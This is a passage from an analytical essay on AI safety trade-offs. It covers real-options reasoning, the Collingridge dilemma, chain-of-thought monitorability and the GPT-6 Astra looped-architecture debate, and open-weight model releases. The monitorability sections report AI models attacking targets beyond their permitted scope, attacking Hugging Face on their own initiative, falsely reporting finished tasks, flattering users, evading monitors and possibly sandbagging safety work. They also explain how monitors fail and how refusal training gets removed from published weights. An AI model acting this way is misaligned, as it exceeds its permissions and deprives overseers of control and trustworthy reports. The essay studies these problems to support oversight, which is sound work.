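Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized a related idea in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They treated a company's chance to invest as similar to a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. This approach is called *real options*. Fisher describes its basic case, in which a company can build a factory but could never recover the cost.

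Suppose the factory costs 1,000 and makes one unit a year forever. The unit sells for 100 this year. From next year the price will be either 150 or 50 permanently, with equal odds, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now brings in an expected 1,100 in present value, for an expected profit of 100, so the factory passes the usual test. If the company waits a year, it can build only if the price rises, for a profit of 650. The chance of that is one half, so waiting is worth about 295 today after discounting, nearly three times as much as building now. Dixit and Pindyck concluded that companies should count the lost option to wait as part of the cost of an investment.

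Later work showed that quasi-option value and Dixit and Pindyck's option value differ, although Fisher had argued that they were equivalent. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) sets out the exact difference. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one has waited. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net gain from being able to wait and learn, compared with the best choice available if one had to decide now or never. In the product example, quasi-option value is 4 and Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 16 − 14 = 2.

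A positive Dixit-Pindyck value means that waiting is better, but a positive quasi-option value means only that learning is worth something, which may be less than the benefit given up by waiting. In the product example, if the chance of danger is 5%, learning is worth 1.25, but the irreversible design is worth 3 more before learning is counted, so it remains the better choice. At 20%, learning is worth 4 and the irreversible design's advantage is only 2, so it is no longer the better choice. Traeger thinks that Dixit and Pindyck's measure is probably the simpler decision rule and that quasi-option value better explains what is at stake.

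Economists have few estimates of how large these values are in practice. The OECD chapter reports that Bulte and colleagues (2002) studied forests in Costa Rica and found that uncertainty did justify more conservation, but that it mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation right, for instance by counting what the forests are worth to people in other countries. By contrast, Corrigan and colleagues (2008) ran a small survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, and found that the value of waiting a year to learn more exceeded 75% of what people would pay on average. For AI too, a rough estimate of the danger may matter more than a refined calculation of option value.

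### When keeping options open doesn't pay

The case for waiting depends on learning something useful in time. If the developer's tests would detect a real danger only half the time, with no false alarms, the reversible design in the example would be worth 13.5, slightly less than the irreversible one. The tests would have to detect at least 60% of real dangers to justify giving up 3. A developer that keeps its options open but spends nothing on finding out whether the danger is real may therefore be giving up value for flexibility it can't use.

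Waiting also doesn't reveal every fact. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that early technologies keep changing and that many of their effects appear only after people use them widely and build them into daily life. A developer that keeps a model in the laboratory for a year may learn little about how strangers would misuse it. In such cases the developer can better keep its options open by allowing a use that it can later stop, such as offering the model from its own servers. The reversible design in the example works this way, and the developer sells it from the start while it waits for the facts.

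Waiting also means giving up some immediate benefit. Bernanke's rule for companies, given in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), is to invest once the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. The reversible design gives up 3 now and saves an expected 5 later, so a developer should accept an initial sacrifice of up to 5 for it. But if its disadvantage never went away, so that it yielded 7 in the later period too, its expected value would fall to 13 and the irreversible design would be better.

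A delay does less harm if it only postpones a benefit than if it destroys it. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and later returns either 4 or nothing, with equal odds. Going ahead now is worth 1 on average. Waiting until the outcome is clear is worth 1.5 on average, before discounting for the delay. Waiting is therefore better if the delayed project keeps more than two thirds of its value. A slightly better office program probably would, but a medical system whose first patients would die during the delay might not.

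A rival can take away the chance to wait. In Fisher's version of the factory example, an opportunity that the company passes up this year will still exist next year. But suppose a second developer might release an irreversible product that exposes everyone to the same danger and raises the cost of mitigation to 40 for both. The first developer, having chosen the reversible design, would get 7 + 10 − 6 = 11. If it thinks the chance of that release is above 40%, it does better by choosing the irreversible design itself. If both developers reason this way, each gets 14 when it could have had 16. Each would prefer to choose the reversible design if it were confident enough that the other would too, so both would benefit from a promise that each could check.

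Even a developer with no rivals may choose badly if other people would suffer most of the harm. If it bore only 10 of the 30 in damage, it would value the irreversible design at 18 and the reversible one at 16. Its calculation would be correct from its own point of view, and a better estimate of the danger's probability would change its choice only if that estimate were above 60%.

The original proofs by Arrow, Fisher and Henry also cover only all-or-nothing decisions and benefits that rise linearly, as *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains. Many decisions about AI are matters of degree, such as how many customers get access to a model. Other economists had concluded that the prospect of learning often fails to favour the more flexible choice in such cases. Narain and colleagues argue that these economists mistook sufficient conditions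 for necessary ones, and that the result holds widely.

They accept two exceptions. One requires an unusually shaped benefit function that they consider unlikely in practice. The other concerns a person who is deciding how much to save and will soon learn what return the savings will earn. Saving more leaves more choices open. But if the saver cares strongly about having a steady income to spend, the prospect of learning the return can lead to less saving, because the saver will be able to divide the money better later and can afford to spend more now. They call this a special case, since cost-benefit analysis normally just adds up benefits over time. A start-up that must cover its payroll every month may be closer to this case than a government planning a forest.

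### Irreversibility on both sides

A cautious choice can be irreversible too, because people can't recover the money and years they spend on a safeguard, and a rule can outlast the reason for it. The OECD chapter describes irreversible losses on both sides of the climate change debate. Some people argue for postponing emission cuts because climate science is advancing quickly and governments can't recover money spent on needless cuts. But if warming is real, it continues while they wait, and some of the damage is permanent. An analysis that counts only one of these losses will favour the option whose loss it leaves out.

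In the product example, a developer that mitigates without knowing whether the danger is real pays 5. A developer that waits pays 5 only a fifth of the time, or 1 on average. The whole quasi-option value of 4 is money the developer saves by not buying mitigation that turns out to be unnecessary. So the argument for the reversible design is also an argument against spending too early on safety.

Now suppose a legislature requires the mitigation from the start in a law that nobody can repeal. The reversible design would then be worth 12, less than the 14 the developer would have achieved by choosing the irreversible design and accepting the danger. A permanent ban on the product would be worth nothing. At a 20% chance of a danger costing 30, both laws would do more harm than the mistake they were meant to prevent. If the danger would instead cost 300 and developers wouldn't pay 40 to avert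 it, the irreversible design would be worth −40, and even the ban would be better.

Waiting to buy mitigation works only if the developer can get it in time. If mitigation takes two years to build and the danger would arrive within one, a developer that waits for proof has in effect decided not to mitigate. Preparation can solve this problem at a lower cost. In the example, the developer could spend up to 2 preparing to mitigate quickly and still do as well as with the irreversible design. It might hire specialists or test an emergency procedure without running the full system. Supporters of *radical optionality* similarly argue that governments should build the capacity to act before they commit to detailed rules.

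Staying flexible therefore sometimes means doing more now. Narain and colleagues show this with a company that must decide how much machinery to buy before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. A small stock of machinery leaves the company the widest range of possible output if workers can easily do the machines' job, and a large stock does if they can't. A developer that is unsure whether it will need strong security is in a similar position. It can wait if it could add security quickly later, but if security depends on how its buildings and networks are laid out, it has to pay for some of it now to keep the option open.

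### Collingridge's dilemma

The calculations so far assume that someone can put rough numbers on the danger. David Collingridge, a British scholar who studied how societies control technology, thought this was usually impossible when it would help most. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he described what people now call the *Collingridge dilemma*. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

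His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but it could not have foreseen smog or the harm from leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the harm, but by then other technologies depended on the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

Collingridge had little hope that better forecasts would solve the problem, and wanted people to make later control cheaper instead. According to Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), he considered a decision easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only small damage that they can undo quickly and cheaply. Both conditions matter, since being able to withdraw a product in an hour is of little use to a company that takes three years to notice the product is dangerous.

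Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes Collingridge's practical advice. If nobody knows what it would cost to remedy a mistake, people should prefer options with low fixed costs, since they lose less by abandoning them. A system of many small units is easier to change than one that relies on a few large ones. Collingridge's warning signs of inflexibility included long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in projects including nuclear power, high-rise housing, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. Large units often have lower running costs, so following his advice means giving up some economies of scale.

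Collingridge also warned that forecasts can help entrench a technology. Electricity planners who feared shortages assumed demand would grow strongly and built large power stations. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply by using more, so the forecast came true and seemed to justify building more. Nobody found out how a smaller system with more efficient appliances would have performed. He called this the *hedging circle*. He thought competition could narrow choices too, because firms or countries that all expect the same future compete to reach it faster and stop exploring alternatives.

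Croy objects that Collingridge's advice to stay flexible depends on the forecasts he rejected. Collingridge admitted that flexibility is expensive, so somebody has to decide how much is worth having. A planner in 1908 who couldn't foresee air pollution couldn't have worked out the cost of monitoring it either. The mistakes that flexibility guards against might be rare or trivial, and people searching for a cure for AIDS may reasonably accept a less flexible approach to save time. If we were truly ignorant, Croy argues, we would have no reason to prefer one path over another and might as well choose at random.

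Croy answers that ignorance comes in degrees. By 1990 people could predict the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of petrol cars. When knowledge is very poor, he recommends developing several alternatives and making sure that some, though not necessarily all, are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to keep scrutinising it after the first decision, but didn't explain how to identify them or give them real influence against powerful interests.

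Croy is right that nobody can judge what flexibility is worth without some view of the danger. But that view can be very rough when staying flexible means giving up little. If the reversible design gave up only 0.5 instead of 3, it would be the better choice whenever the probability of danger was above 2%, and a developer would hardly need a forecast to suspect that the risk was at least that high. If it gave up 7, the probability would have to exceed 28%, and the developer would need real evidence.

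## Model design and the cost of reading a model's reasoning

Most AI models that reason before they answer do so in text that people can read. Developers adopted this design because it made models more capable. It also gave them a cheap way to look for misbehaviour, which they could lose if they switched to a design that performs better.

### Reasoning in writing

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model passes a large set of numbers through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how much it can work out in one pass. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that reasoning models get around this limit much as a person does a long calculation on paper. The model writes down an intermediate result, then continues with that result as input. Researchers call this written reasoning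 the model's *chain of thought*.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, described how reading a model's reasoning can help with safety. In an ordinary model, results from the later layers can get back to the earlier ones only through the text the model writes. If a task needs more consecutive steps than the layers provide, the model has to write down some of its reasoning. Planning an attack on a well-defended computer system would probably need that many steps, but telling a user that a failed task had succeeded would not.

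*Monitorability* is how well an overseer can detect a model's misbehaviour from what the model exposes. The model's written reasoning only has to contain enough for the overseer to recognise the misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, points out that it doesn't have to be a complete record of what happens inside the model. Monitorability also depends on the overseer. For example, a monitor that can't read French can't use honest reasoning written in French.

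The safety tax of reading a model's reasoning is fairly low because the model writes that reasoning anyway. A developer mostly pays for a second model to read it, though this cost still adds up for a popular product. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all outside use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools.

In return, the developer can learn why a model did something. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the simulated hacking exercises it was given. Its chain of thought showed that it had considered which targets were allowed. It often asked for permission, and in some cases it went ahead after recognising that the only replies were automated. Without the chain of thought, an evaluator could have concluded that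 Astra had misunderstood the rules.

In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on their own initiative. Investigators of that attack also depended on the models' reasoning. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), a policy researcher says that reading it was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

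Developers have to avoid shaping a model's written reasoning during training if they want it to stay informative. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) explains that the company's rule is to reward a model for its results and not grade its reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. If trainers punished bad thoughts, the model might learn to stop writing them down and still act on them. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning product, o1-preview, mainly to protect it from such pressure.

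Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to read a model's reasoning fragile, and Guan and colleagues list several ways to lose it. Developers may reward short reasoning to save computing power. Training on final answers may change the reasoning indirectly. Larger models can do more in one pass and may need to write out less of their reasoning. New designs might also reason in internal numbers instead of text, which researchers have nicknamed *neuralese*. Each of these changes could make a model cheaper or more capable, so a developer could lose this safeguard without deciding to give it up.

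### How OpenAI measured monitorability

In December 2025 OpenAI published a set of 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments and summarised the results in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In each test, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did.

Some tests change one thing about the model's situation, such as adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Others use problems that can be solved in only a few ways and check whether the monitor can find one of those ways in the reasoning. One such problem is a physics question about the speed of a muon, which experts could solve in three ways. The last group of tests looks for misbehaviour that the researchers can confirm independently. For example, if a model's program passes the tests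 for an impossible coding task, the model must have cheated.

The score multiplies two rates:

$$\text{monitorability} = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}.$$

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Guan and colleagues chose this measure because how often a model misbehaves doesn't by itself affect the score.

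Hints need an extra step, because a model may choose the hinted answer by chance. Suppose it picks a certain option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint accounts for the rise of 60 percentage points, so at least 60/85, or about 71%, of the matching answers must be due to it. A monitor gets a full score for its true positive rate if it flags at least that share. This is somewhat lenient, because the true share could be higher. It would be 94% if the model followed the hint 80% of the time and otherwise chose that option at its usual 25% rate.

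In almost every setting, monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Weak monitors also gained more from extra computing power when they could read the reasoning, which matters if developers have to supervise models more capable than any monitor they trust.

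The results were worse for misbehaviour that takes little thought. When a model falsely claimed to have finished a job after its tools failed, its reasoning sometimes contained no sign of the lie. Monitors also did very poorly at spotting flattery in one set of tests, where models judged whether people in real-life anecdotes were in the wrong.

OpenAI also checked whether the tests could detect a loss of monitorability. It trained some models to obscure their reasoning, and their monitorability scores fell. But when the training targeted only three topics, the score dropped in just one of the 13 evaluations. A developer with fewer tests could easily miss an accidental change of that size.

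Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, did not seem to reduce monitorability much. Guan and colleagues based this finding on only two large training runs, and monitorability dropped considerably partway through one of them. They warned that the finding might not hold at a larger scale.

### The monitorability tax

A developer can get more readable reasoning by using a smaller model and letting it work for longer. OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of computing power, then ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A large model that reasoned briefly and a smaller one that reasoned at length could do about equally well on maths, science and coding. The smaller model was easier to monitor but took more computing power to run. OpenAI uses the term *monitorability tax* both for this extra computing power and for a small loss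 of capability from switching to the smaller model.

Let $c$ be the computing power a model uses per token and $n$ the number of tokens it writes. In computing power, the tax is

$$\frac{c_{\text{small}}\, n_{\text{small}}}{c_{\text{large}}\, n_{\text{large}}} - 1.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the large model uses 4 units of compute per token and writes 500 tokens, or 2,000 units in total. The small model uses 1 unit per token and writes 3,000 tokens, or 3,000 units in total. The tax is 50%, which is within a developer's safety budget of 60%. If a new design then cut the large model's total by a quarter, to 1,500 units, the tax would rise to 100%. The developer would no longer choose the small model, even though it would use no more compute than before and be just as easy to monitor.

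OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance may have affected the comparison, and one model did not fit the trend. The tests resembled the tasks used in training, and the comparison ignored how long users would have to wait. The study therefore shows that the exchange is possible but doesn't establish a rate that developers could rely on for other kinds of work.

For now, this tax is easy to reverse. The developer can choose a different model and reasoning effort for each use, and accept the tax only where the risk justifies more readable reasoning. It can also ask a model follow-up questions about an answer and read the reasoning behind its replies. Follow-up questions improved monitorability most when the model had originally reasoned little, and the developer can reserve them for suspicious cases. By contrast, a design that moves reasoning out of the text is built into the model during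 training.

### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used *recurrent depth*, also called a looped transformer, in its model Astra. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. A model with this design passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so it can reason more without writing text.

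According to The Information, OpenAI's method resembles one that Geiping and colleagues published in 2025. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains that rerunning layers in this way adds depth to the work on a single token. For example, suppose a 60-layer model runs 20 of its layers four times. A signal then passes through 40 + 4 × 20 = 120 layers before the model writes anything. The model can do twice as many consecutive steps of hidden work without storing more parameters.

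Kahn reports that the method can make models considerably more efficient, which is commercially appealing because many businesses complain about the price of the most advanced ones. The efficiency gain itself neither helps nor harms safety, but the change that produces it also hides some of the model's reasoning.

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of the non-profit Redwood Research responded before OpenAI had published its tests. If the report was accurate, Greenblatt wrote, the new design might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He understood from the report that Astra's hidden reasoning was limited. His main worry, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, was that OpenAI or others would keep extending it until almost all of a model's reasoning was hidden. Shlegeris warned that OpenAI would now be able to greatly increase the recurrence and destroy the value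 of the chain of thought.

Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the only figure he gave. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and could do little in a single pass, so Hashim infers that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and other OpenAI researchers told the press that the company had limited it. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's statement.

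Some critics then moderated their views. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report very bad if true, but now called the design less bad than he had assumed. Another researcher compared limited looping to adding more ordinary layers, which developers have done for years without much protest. She said she would worry more if Astra ran about a hundred passes per token. These reactions suggest that the amount of recurrence matters more than whether a model has any, but outsiders still depend on OpenAI to know how many passes Astra runs per token.

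### The drop in Astra's monitorability

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and reported in the system card that its own tests showed a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's chain of thought. Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra writes less and often leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. When Astra reasoned for longer, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained in two.

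Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions, as OpenAI's real ones do, generally did worse with Astra than with Sol. Those that saw only actions did better, though OpenAI attributes some of that improvement to flaws in the tests.

The company also measured *controllability*, which is how well a model follows instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase. High controllability is a bad sign, because a model that can shape its reasoning might also make it misleading. The table compares each model's controllability with two figures from a simulation of how it would have handled 54,218 real tasks from OpenAI's staff.

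| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions followed in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Tasks flagged for serious misbehaviour | 73 | 34 |
| Tasks in which the reasoning showed awareness of a possible test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model, followed the instructions in only 1.7% of cases. When OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave without being detected, it evaded some monitors more often than Sol had. However, a specialised monitor with access to both reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt in the main sabotage test.

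Astra can also do much more without writing out its reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the maths tasks it can handle this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long a person would need. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that Greenblatt described the model as apparently able to solve hard competition maths "entirely in its head". OpenAI has no current plans to let customers use Astra with its reasoning switched off.

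OpenAI argues that releasing Astra was still reasonable because the model behaves better than Sol. Astra received less than half as many serious flags. But a monitor may flag a model less often if the model reveals less, and a model may behave better if it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had mentioned a possible test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That supports OpenAI's case, though the check can't exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test without mentioning it.

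Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found mentions of being tested in 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on how much the model reasoned. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects more broadly that several of OpenAI's arguments for Astra's good behaviour rely on reading its chain of thought. On 9 September OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

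### Disagreement about the cause

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture changes don't explain the rise in controllability, and fairly confident that nobody did much direct grading of Astra's reasoning. Controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Across several generations of models, it also rose with the ability to solve problems without writing out reasoning. Tomek Korbak, lead author on the 2025 paper, now works at OpenAI and attributes the loss of monitorability to a jump in intelligence.

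*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this is probably not the whole explanation. The decline was larger than earlier trends implied, and apparently nobody had predicted it. As recently as March, OpenAI researchers had found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability. The essay suggests other possible causes, including accidental pressure on the reasoning during training and the many descriptions of AI monitoring now in models' training data. It also argues that recurrent depth contributed more than OpenAI admits. The essay offers no experiment that separates these causes, and OpenAI's evidence so far is a correlation.

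The answer affects which mitigations are worth adopting. If the loops caused much of the decline, OpenAI could regain monitorability by returning to an ordinary design. If general capability caused it, a developer that gave up the loops would lose efficiency and gain little safety. OpenAI's explanation is therefore the more worrying one, according to the essay, because it would apply to every developer that builds a sufficiently capable model.

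On 6 September, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they have become much more capable without any written reasoning. He thinks better training methods may still reverse some of this.

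In the same essay he promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He also wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Companies don't usually speak this strongly about their own safeguards. OpenAI has acted on such concerns at least once, when it paused internal Astra work that did not meet its new security rules.

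But Pachocki did not specify what would trigger the promise. In the system card, OpenAI similarly commits to accept no further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it doesn't give the limit. In the terms used earlier, the company has accepted that there is a minimum effect, $E_{\min}$, but hasn't said how high it is. OpenAI alone decides when monitoring has fallen below it. Pachocki also sees a strong argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly, which is that defenders will need them against other people's AI. That argument is likely to seem most urgent when rivals are close, which is also when OpenAI would lose the most by withholding a model.

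### How the design could become hard to give up

Nothing known about Astra suggests that OpenAI can no longer return to an ordinary design at a reasonable price, but returning later could be much more expensive.

One cost of switching to a more readable design later is retraining. A developer can raise a model's reasoning effort by changing a setting, but it has to choose the model's layers and loops before training. Running a looped model with fewer loops might recover some readable reasoning, but the model would probably lose some of the capability that the loops provided. Otherwise the developer has to train a replacement and wait for it. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) notes that dropping a design that is hard to monitor is cheaper early in its development. For example, a developer that drops the design after a prototype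 might waste only 1% of the computing power needed for the final training run.

Competition could make the technique more expensive to forgo. Several researchers told Kahn they were less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Suppose deeper loops would cut the cost of running a model by 20%. While nobody uses them, a developer that declines them gives up some extra profit, which it can afford to do. Once its rivals have adopted them and lowered their prices to match, its costs are 25% above theirs, and it can no longer afford to decline.

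A mistaken belief could start this race as easily as a real design change. If other companies wrongly concluded that OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning, they might abandon it too, and Pachocki gave this as his reason for replying so quickly. OpenAI's secrecy about the architecture makes such a mistake more likely. A company that wants its rivals to keep their models' reasoning readable therefore has a reason to let someone verify that it is doing the same.

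Tools and habits built around a model design can also make that design hard to abandon. Alex Mallen, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, expects that models able to reason privately for long periods would learn concepts that people don't understand. Groups of AI agents might then exchange internal numbers instead of sentences because it is more efficient. Switching back to natural language would then be a "huge cost" for companies, because they would have to replace both the model and the way their agents share memory and divide up work. This is a forecast, and no developer is known to run its products this way.

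OpenAI's substantial investment in existing safety tools, however, gives it a reason to keep its models' reasoning readable. Its monitoring, its incident investigations and parts of its alignment testing rely on readable text, and they would lose much of their value if that text stopped being informative. This path dependence favours safety, and it probably helps explain why OpenAI limited the loops in Astra. It would be weaker at a new company that had never built such tools.

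Micah Carroll, who works on these risks at OpenAI, expects monitoring to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers soon. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that it will be a bottleneck for irresponsible developers too, because few customers would want a capable system that nobody can trust. If so, the market will penalise models that hide too much of their reasoning. But customers would mainly notice failures that hurt them, and a model that quietly underperformed in its developer's safety tests could still be an excellent product. Readable reasoning benefits both the company that has it and everyone else exposed to the model, so the essay predicts that companies will give up too much of it unless they agree on a common limit.

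### Monitoring internal activity

Even without readable text, developers can inspect the numbers inside a model as it runs, which researchers call *activations*. The probe in Anthropic's screening system for weapons requests already does this, and the whole system adds about 1% to computing costs, so this type of monitoring can fit within a small safety budget.

However, that probe is designed to detect a known kind of request, and a plan that nobody anticipated is harder to recognise. Someone reading a chain of thought can notice an odd idea without searching for it, while a probe generally needs examples of what to detect. Developers now find some of those examples by reading chains of thought. If the reasoning text became uninformative before they had built good probes, they would need another source of examples, perhaps models deliberately trained to misbehave.

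Pachocki sees great value in combining both approaches by training monitors with direct access to a network's internals. OpenAI is also working on *confessions*, in which a model reports its own misbehaviour. But Korbak said chain-of-thought monitoring has no good substitute at present, and OpenAI says it is uncertain whether these efforts will succeed. Activation monitoring may become a replacement, but a developer can't yet count on having it in time.

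Looped models might even be easier to read internally. One commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argued that looping forces a model's internal state to stay in a form that the model could turn into words after any pass, which might keep that state closer to concepts people understand. The commenter had found some support for this in a short research project, and another commenter had got the same impression from working with Huginn, an openly available looped model. These are early results on models far less capable than Astra, but they are a reason not to assume that every loop makes a model harder to oversee.

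The remaining option is to monitor only the model's actions. OpenAI expects that many highly destructive actions would be obvious to a monitor that couldn't see the reasoning. Subtler misbehaviour would not be obvious, especially deliberate underperformance in safety research, which looks much like a real lack of ability. With only this monitoring, a developer could still stop a model from deleting a database but would know much less about whether to trust the model's work.

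### Designs that keep reasoning readable

Developers can also treat monitorability as a requirement when they design a model. The simplest way is to limit how much a model can work out between pieces of readable text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a measure of this from Google DeepMind researchers. *Opaque serial depth* is roughly the longest chain of consecutive steps that a model can compute without passing through readable text. In the invented example, the looped model's opaque serial depth would be about twice that of the same model without loops.

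Limiting the loops per token may not be enough. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* argues that some looped designs let later tokens reuse internal results from deep in earlier passes. Hidden reasoning could then continue from one token to the next, so even a modest depth per token would allow a lot of it over a long task. Korbak and colleagues' claim that information can return to the earlier layers only through the text would no longer hold. Pachocki's "factor of two" would be less reassuring if Astra worked this way, but it isn't publicly known whether it does. A useful limit would have to apply to the whole task, including anything agents pass to one another.

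Other design choices could help. Companies could require agents to communicate in ordinary language, and they could keep a model's private reasoning separate from the messages developers have to supervise. Separating them would address the first of Pachocki's three reasons. OpenAI is also looking for training methods that encourage readable reasoning without teaching models to hide things. No one has yet shown that these ideas work on a frontier model, and their safety tax is unknown.

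Under Redwood Research's proposal, companies could still use recurrence, but they would report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models and the results of tests of how well those models can reason without showing it. The reports would cover internal prototypes as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, so that people could discuss a design before a company had committed to it. Outside experts would check the figures, if necessary by interviewing staff instead of inspecting the architecture. Each company would also publish a policy on how it trades off performance against monitorability and what evidence would justify a deeper design.

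Some of this already has a basis in existing commitments. In the 2025 paper, Pachocki and his co-authors asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the European Union's code of practice turns such reporting into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

A ban on recurrent designs would be simpler to write, but developers could get similar hidden depth by stacking ordinary layers at a higher price. The public would then lose the efficiency of loops without getting more readable models. If looped models turn out to be easier to interpret from the inside, the ban would also block a safer design. A limit on measured depth avoids some of these problems, especially if a company can exceed it by showing that overseers can still detect misbehaviour.

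Only the developers have the numbers needed to judge whether such a limit is worthwhile. Under the formula from the previous section, the reversible design is better when $p\,[\min(D, M) - m] > s$, where $s$ is the efficiency that a company gives up by avoiding deeper loops, $p$ is the chance that it will later need the readable reasoning, and $M$ is the cost of getting that reasoning back after the company and its rivals have built on the new design. OpenAI believes that the loops have done little harm at Astra's depth. If so, the case for removing them is weak. Each deeper design changes the comparison, and a company can test a prototype for monitorability before paying for the full training run.

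## Publishing model weights

A developer that regrets a model's design can train another model, but one that regrets publishing a model's weights can only take down its own copy. Everyone who has downloaded the file can keep running it, alter it and pass it on. More than 200 companies and other organisations, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asks policymakers not to prohibit open models but acknowledges that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". If a published model turns out to be dangerous, people therefore have to limit the harm by means other than withdrawing it.

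### Mitigations lost and kept

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see what people ask it, close the accounts of those who misuse it, add a new filter overnight or withdraw the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people had used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company banned and reported the accounts, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had been running a published model on their own computers, its developer would probably never have known.

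Whoever runs a published model has to supply these controls instead. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) summarises guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia, which warns that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". A bank can monitor its own copy and check a digital signature to confirm that nobody has tampered with the file, but someone planning an attack won't do either. Licences don't help much, since people allegedly used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes despite a licence that forbade it.

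Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo that training in the published weights. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers tested 21 popular open models and could get around the built-in protections of every one. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a common label for versions without refusals.

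Other defences work no matter which model an attacker uses. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra describes four layers of protection against a biological attack. The first is limiting access to dangerous information, and publishing a model's weights weakens it. The other three are screening orders for DNA and RNA, detecting misuse early, and responding quickly and identifying the attacker. Guerra points out that getting information from a model is only a small step towards an attack, so defenders have further chances to stop it.

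A developer that publishes its model weights avoids the cost of monitoring users, but DNA suppliers, hospitals and governments then have to pay for stronger defences. The safety tax falls on people who had no say in the release, and whether a mitigation is affordable depends on their budgets instead of the developer's.

### Safeguards in the weights

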